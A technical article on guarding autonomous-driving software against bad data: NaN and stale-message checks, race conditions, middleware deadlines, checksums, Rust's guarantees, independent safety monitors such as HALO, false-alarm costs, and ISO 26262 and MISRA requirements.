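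Three reviewers arrived at these numbers by judgement, without adding the checks and repeating the tests. ASTAA also tested software by sending it bad values and usually left timestamps alone, so most of the bugs it found are the kind that input checks can stop. These checks probably help less with stale data and race conditions.

### A guard for obstacle messages

Programmers usually put such checks in an input guard. Suppose a detector sends the planner a list of objects ten times a second. A guard for these messages could look like this in outline:

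```
check(m):
    step = (m.counter - last_counter) mod 256
    last_counter = m.counter
    if not (step >= 1 && step <= 3)                    return "order"

    age = now - m.measured_at
    if not (age >= -20 ms && age <= 100 ms)            return "age"

    if not (m.count == m.objects.size()
            && m.count <= 500)                         return "size"

    for each object in m.objects:
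        if any of its numbers is NaN or infinite       return "not finite"
        if not (abs(x) <= 80 m && abs(y) <= 80 m)      return "position"
        if not (speed >= 0 && speed <= 80 m/s)         return "speed"
        if not (length > 0 && length <= 30 m)          return "length"

    return "ok"
```

Each range condition specifies the allowed values, so a NaN would fail it even without the separate NaN test. The separate test makes the error report more precise and still catches NaNs if a colleague later reverses a comparison.

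The counter goes up by one with each message and returns to 0 after 255. A step of 0 means a repeated message, and a step above 3 means that more than two are missing. The second line updates `last_counter` even when the guard rejects a message, so the guard can recover after a gap. Suppose the last counter was 10, five messages are lost, and the next is number 16. The guard rejects it because the step is 6, then accepts number 17. If the guard updated `last_counter` only for accepted messages, it would compare every later message with 10 and reject them all until the counter returned to 11, about 25 seconds later.

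Fixed ranges are sometimes too loose, because a steering angle that is normal in a car park is dangerous on a motorway. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a driverless racing car with a steering limit of 24 degrees at speeds below 35 miles per hour and 10 degrees at speeds above 100. The limit falls steadily between those speeds.

The guard can't detect that a cyclist's position is wrong if the position is plausible. The planner also needs a timer to identify when the detector stops sending data.

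### How old is too old?

Developers can derive an age limit from the distance the vehicle may safely travel on old data:

age limit = tolerated position error / speed

The HALO team considered 20 metres the longest distance their car could safely drive without a new satellite position. At a typical racing speed of 40 metres per second, this gave a time limit of 0.5 seconds. The limit holds only for that speed, because at 175 miles per hour, which these cars can reach, the car would travel 39 metres in 0.5 seconds.

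| Situation | Speed | Tolerated error | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car without a new satellite position | 40 m/s | 20 m | 0.5 s |
| Car approaching a stopped lorry on a motorway | 30 m/s | 6 m | 0.2 s |
| Car in a town | 10 m/s | 1 m | 0.1 s |

Data also keep ageing after the guard accepts them. On the motorway, the planner may use a message for another 0.1 seconds until the next one arrives, so the guard should accept only messages up to 0.1 seconds old (the 100-millisecond limit in the code).

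If the software corrects for both vehicles' known movement, only unexpected movement causes an error. When a vehicle ahead starts braking at *a* metres per second squared, the error after *t* seconds is ½*at*². With braking of 6 metres per second squared, the error reaches a tolerated limit of 0.5 metres after about 0.4 seconds.

Planned trajectories can have a longer age limit because they describe the next few seconds. A 2025 version of Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator* had a default limit of 1 second. At 30 metres per second, a car could travel 30 metres on a plan that doesn't account for a new obstacle.

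### What to do with a rejected message

| Response | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | One bad point among thousands | If every point is bad, the road looks empty |
| Reuse the last good message | A gap of one or two messages | The data become stale |
| Slow down | A longer gap | The car may still be steering on bad data |
| Stop | No usable data | The car may block a lane, or skid if it brakes too hard |

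A careless response can replace one defect with another. This code reuses the last good message whenever the guard rejects a new one:

```
if (check(m) == "ok")
    last_good = m
last_good.measured_at = now        // the mistake
publish(last_good)
```

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a cyclist stopped 30 metres ahead, and a fault puts a NaN in every message for 2 seconds. The cyclist is then 10 metres away, but the planner still receives a distance of 30 metres with a current timestamp. The guard has turned a NaN defect into a stale-data defect that the planner's age check can't detect. Without the third line, the old timestamp would remain and the age check would detect the stale data.

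When one object in a message contains a NaN, a careful guard would keep the valid objects and pass on the bad one as an obstacle of unknown position, so that the planner can slow down. Deleting the bad object is unsafe because it could be a cyclist. If the guard instead always rejects the whole message, a permanent NaN in one distant object makes the planner lose all the others.

The response should also become stronger as the fault continues. A planner could reuse the last message until that message reaches the age limit, then slow the car, and then stop it. The planner should not return to normal at the first good message, because an intermittent fault would then make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. The HALO car resumes only after 5 seconds without a request to stop.

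Autoware's default response to an invalid trajectory is weaker. According to Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator*, the planning component's last module checks each trajectory before the controller receives it. By default, the module publishes an invalid trajectory anyway and reports an error in a diagnostics message, to which another module must then react. It can instead be set to publish the last valid trajectory, with or without a gentle stop.

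Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Checker* lists the checks, which include tests for NaN and infinity. Many of the default limits are very loose. The planned speed may differ from the actual speed by up to 100 metres per second, and the car may be up to 100 metres to the side of its trajectory. Such limits catch corrupted numbers and cause few false alarms, but they let many dangerous plans through.

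One check has a stricter default. If a new trajectory lies more than 0.5 metres to the side of the previous one, the validator reuses the last valid trajectory and slows the car at 1 metre per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need about 450 metres to stop, so this response is better suited to a brief fault on an empty road than to an obstacle ahead.

Restarting a crashed module is another common response. Hutchison and colleagues advise against restarting modules silently. For example, a restarted tracker has lost every object's history, and the planner needs to be notified of that loss.

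### Data that can't change while in use

Input guards don't prevent race conditions, because another callback can change the data after the check. One protection is an *immutable snapshot*, a copy that no part of the program can change. The tracker builds a complete new list of objects, then replaces the pointer to the old list in one indivisible step:

```
tracker:    new_list = build complete list
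            current = new_list            (one indivisible step)

planner:    my_list = current             (once, at the start of a cycle)
            use only my_list until the command is sent
```

The planner sees either the whole old list or the whole new one, so it can't combine parts of both. The program can also count how many callbacks are using a list and release it only after the last one finishes, which prevents crashes like Nav2's, where one callback released a map that another was reading. The program needs extra memory because several versions of the list may exist at once.

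Snapshots don't protect data that two callbacks update. If each copies the list, changes its copy and publishes it, the one that publishes last erases the other's change. corrode's *Rust Prevents Data Races, Not Race Conditions* demonstrates this with four threads that each add 1 to a counter 100,000 times. Each thread reads the counter in one indivisible step and writes the new value in another. The total should be 400,000, but two runs gave 305,352 and 168,582.

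A *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time, prevents this if the thread holds it for the whole operation. The tracker must lock the list before matching a detection to an object and unlock it only after updating that object, so that the clean-up callback can't delete the cyclist in between. But holding a lock for a long time makes other callbacks wait, and two threads that take the same two locks in opposite orders can deadlock.

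Giving a list a fixed capacity prevents it from using up the memory, but the programmer must decide what to drop when the list is full. If it can hold 100 objects and the detector finds 120, the program should keep the nearest 100 rather than the first 100, and report the overflow.

### Deadlines and checksums

The middleware can do some of the timing checks. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* describes three that matter here:

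| Setting | What it limits | What happens when the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Time between messages | ROS 2 runs a callback, if the programmer has written one |
| Lifespan | Time between sending and receiving a message | ROS 2 drops the message silently |
| Liveliness | Time since the sender last showed it was running | ROS 2 runs a callback, if the programmer has written one |

These limits are usually infinite by default. The ROS 2 design document *ROS QoS* sets the default lifespan to 0, which switches it off. Lifespan also needs synchronised clocks, according to Charles University's *Timing Related Policies*. It doesn't stop software from using a message that arrived on time but has since sat in a variable for a minute.

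Automatic liveliness treats all of a module's channels as alive if any of them has sent a message, so a detector that still sends diagnostics but no longer sends objects passes the check. A deadline on the object channel would detect the missing objects.

Adding a deadline can cut off the data. ROS 2 connects a sender and receiver only if the sender's guarantees meet the receiver's requirements. If a developer gives the planner a deadline of 0.1 seconds but sets none on the detector, the two don't connect, and the planner receives no object data. ROS 2 can report the mismatch to both modules.

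A receiver can measure the gaps between messages with its own monotonic clock, which doesn't need to agree with the sender's. The gap doesn't show how old a message was when it arrived, so the age check is still necessary. Delays can also add up across modules that are each fast enough on their own. For example, five modules in a chain that each take 0.08 seconds meet individual limits of 0.1 seconds but together take 0.4 seconds. Autoware Foundation's *autoware pipeline latency monitor* therefore adds up the delays along the chain and warns if the total is too high.

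The *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, defines stronger protection for messages. The sender adds a counter, an identifier for the type of data, and a *checksum*, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares its result with the checksum.

| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Repeated, lost, delayed or out-of-order message | Counter |
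| Message from the wrong sender | Identifier |
| Changed bits | Checksum |

The receiver must run the check regularly, or it may miss lost and delayed messages, and it must decide how to respond to errors. The check covers only transmission between sender and receiver. If the sender calculates a NaN or puts a two-second-old position in a new message, the checksum and counter are still correct, so the check passes.

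### What Rust rules out

Some programming languages prevent whole groups of these defects. Rust, an alternative to C++ with similar speed, checks which parts of the code may use and change each piece of data when it compiles a program. According to Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions*, safe Rust guarantees that there are no data races but doesn't prevent race conditions in general.

| Defect | What safe Rust does |
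|---|---|
| Two threads change a pose without a lock | Refuses to compile |
| A callback uses a map after its release | Refuses to compile |
| An index lies past the end of an array | Stops the thread with an error |
| Width × height exceeds 32 bits | Reports an error in test builds, but wraps in release builds by default |
| The program converts a NaN to an integer | Returns 0 on every processor |
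| A NaN passes a speed check | Nothing |
| The planner uses an old message | Nothing |
| "Stop" runs before "engage" | Nothing |
| Two threads wait for each other | Nothing |

Rust's guarantee against data races is stronger than a clean report from a thread sanitizer, because it also covers code that no test has run. Rust's ordinary sort function also does not accept a list of floating-point numbers, because NaN has no place in the order, so the programmer must first choose a rule for NaN.

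An index error still stops part of the program. This is usually better than steering with data from neighbouring memory, but a moving car then needs a backup for that part. The guarantees also don't cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe" or any C++ libraries that the program calls. A driving system built on ROS 2 and NVIDIA's libraries would contain a lot of this code.

### Monitors outside the driving software

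Developers can't prevent every defect, so many systems add an independent monitor. Koopman and Wagner recommend pairing the complex, often learned, software that drives (the "actuator") with a simple conventional program (the "monitor"). The monitor shuts the actuator down if the actuator's output or the vehicle's state leaves a defined safe range. All safety requirements apply to the monitor, so engineers can concentrate their strictest methods on a small program. Koopman and Wagner report success with this approach, for example with a monitor that shut down an unmanned vehicle when it went too fast.

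The monitor must be independent in practice. If it reads the same NaN speed as the actuator and makes the same faulty comparison, it will miss the same violation. It should calculate speed from another sensor and run in a separate process, so that a memory error in the driving software can't corrupt it.

Perception is harder to monitor than speed because a missed cyclist leaves nothing in the output to check. *TRIM* (2026) looks for signs of missed objects in a lidar network's internal values over several scans. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the object lists of different perception models in a zone around the car and excludes inconsistent results before combining the rest. It also raises a safety flag, which is essential because the excluded result may come from the only model that detected the cyclist.

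Monitoring matters most near the end of the chain, according to *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers flipped bits during Autoware's calculations and measured how often the final output changed. It changed in 20.3% of cases when the flip was in the steering calculation, 80.2% when it was in the command gate, and much less often when it was in perception. The low figures for perception don't apply to a NaN that stays in a tracking filter. The three control modules they measured each take less than 0.1 milliseconds, so running them twice and comparing the results adds little delay.

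### How HALO stops a racing car

HALO, the safety system on the University of Virginia's racing car, combines several monitors. Important modules regularly send a short message called a *heartbeat*. If the heartbeats stop, a monitor responds, preferably by bringing the car to a gradual stop, because locking the brakes at racing speed can spin it. A gradual stop depends on other modules, so the team also planned for those modules failing.

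| Failed module | How the car stops |
|---|---|
| Steering | The stop module sets the target speed to zero |
| Stop module | The health monitor sets the target speed to zero |
| Speed control | The health monitor sends a moderate brake command |
| Link to the brakes and engine | Operators or race control shut off the engine |
| Health monitor | The stop module detects the missing heartbeat and stops the car |

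Harder and colleagues present three recorded faults. In one, the estimated error of the filter that tracks the car's position reached 35.2 centimetres, just above the limit of 35, while the satellite receiver's estimated error was under 1 centimetre. HALO switched to the satellite data, and the car slowed down because this data arrived 20 times a second instead of 100.

In another case, the module that selects the best position source crashed. The monitor waited 0.5 seconds for a heartbeat, then supplied satellite positions itself. When localisation also crashed, the monitor commanded a stop. At 40 metres per second, the car would travel 20 metres during the wait.

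The third fault occurred while the self-driving car was overtaking another car. The perception system repeatedly missed the other car or wrongly reported that it was safely behind. HALO did not let the self-driving car return to its original lane until enough recent measurements agreed.

These cases show that the responses can work on a real car. They don't give a success rate, and the team had too little track time for systematic tests. The published outline of HALO's data check also has a familiar weakness:

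```
if value < lower or value > upper        reject
else if uncertainty > limit              reject
else                                     use value
```

If the value is NaN, both range comparisons are false, so the program uses the value unless the reported uncertainty is too high. The code on the car may also test for NaN, but anyone who copies this outline should add that test.

### The cost of false alarms

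A monitor that checks a car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about once every 2.8 hours. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false braking, but it delays the response by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 30 metres per second. The reduction is also smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, because the same reflection or patch of spray can affect several scans in a row.

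HALO stops the car after 25 seconds without a signal from race control, even if no other car is on the track, so some stops are needless.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculated how low a monitor's false-alarm rate must be for acting on its alarms to be worthwhile, using learned robot controllers in simulated tasks. One monitor detected 87.9% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, but the rate needed to be below about 1%. Even a monitor that detected every failure would have needed a rate below about 3%. More false alarms are justified in a car, because a missed failure can kill someone, whereas a failure in these tasks wastes effort.

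Monitors of driving plans can have far higher false-alarm rates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's plan matches its stated reasoning. Those that didn't use lane information flagged 5 or 6 of the 9 unsafe plans, but also 28 to 44 of the 91 safe ones, so a car that braked at every alarm would be almost undrivable.

A monitor can also intervene often without helping. In a simulation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that checked only the current state triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the car completed 44% of its missions with or without that monitor. The framework's own monitor, which predicts where a command will lead, improved the success rate.

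### What ISO 26262 and MISRA C++ require

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It ranks risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious, and requires stricter methods at higher levels. According to ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*, the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions but not a system's normal performance. A missing NaN check is therefore within its scope, while a detector that works as designed but misses a cyclist in fog falls under ISO 21448.

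MISRA C++:2023 is a set of rules for writing code in the 2017 version of C++, while ISO 26262 covers the whole development process.

| Defect | ISO 26262, software part | MISRA C++:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity | Range and plausibility checks as ways to detect errors | Advises using floating-point arithmetic "appropriately"; forbids undefined conversions |
| Memory errors | Protection against software that accesses another part's memory | Forbids invalid pointers; advises against reserving memory while the program runs |
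| Stale data | Protection against delayed, lost and repeated messages | No specific rule |
| Race conditions | Protection against deadlocks, faulty synchronisation and data that change during a read | Forbids undefined behaviour, which includes data races but not events in the wrong order |

ISO 26262 leaves the details to developers and doesn't prescribe specific checks such as a NaN test or an age limit of 0.1 seconds. Its annex on *freedom from interference* lists the problems to consider so that a fault in one part of the software doesn't make another part fail. AUTOSAR refers to that annex for its list of message faults. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry, uses the term "silent software" for code that checks its indexes and pointers so that it can't disturb other software's memory.

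The standard's hardware part also rates how well different checks detect sensor faults. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists the ratings as low for a valid-range check, medium for a plausibility check and high for a comparison between sensors. By the standard's ratings, a guard that tests only ranges is therefore a weak defence against sensor faults.

ISO 26262 applies to safety-related GPU code as well as other software, but developers may struggle to show compliance when they use closed libraries such as TensorRT. MISRA C++:2023 requires standard C++. NVIDIA's CUDA language for GPUs adds features outside that standard, so a team that uses them must document and justify the exceptions.

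A network's learned weights cannot be inspected as lines of code under either document. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. Coding rules do apply to the ordinary C++ that prepares a network's input and filters its detections, where a single comparison can determine whether a detected cyclist with a NaN score is kept.
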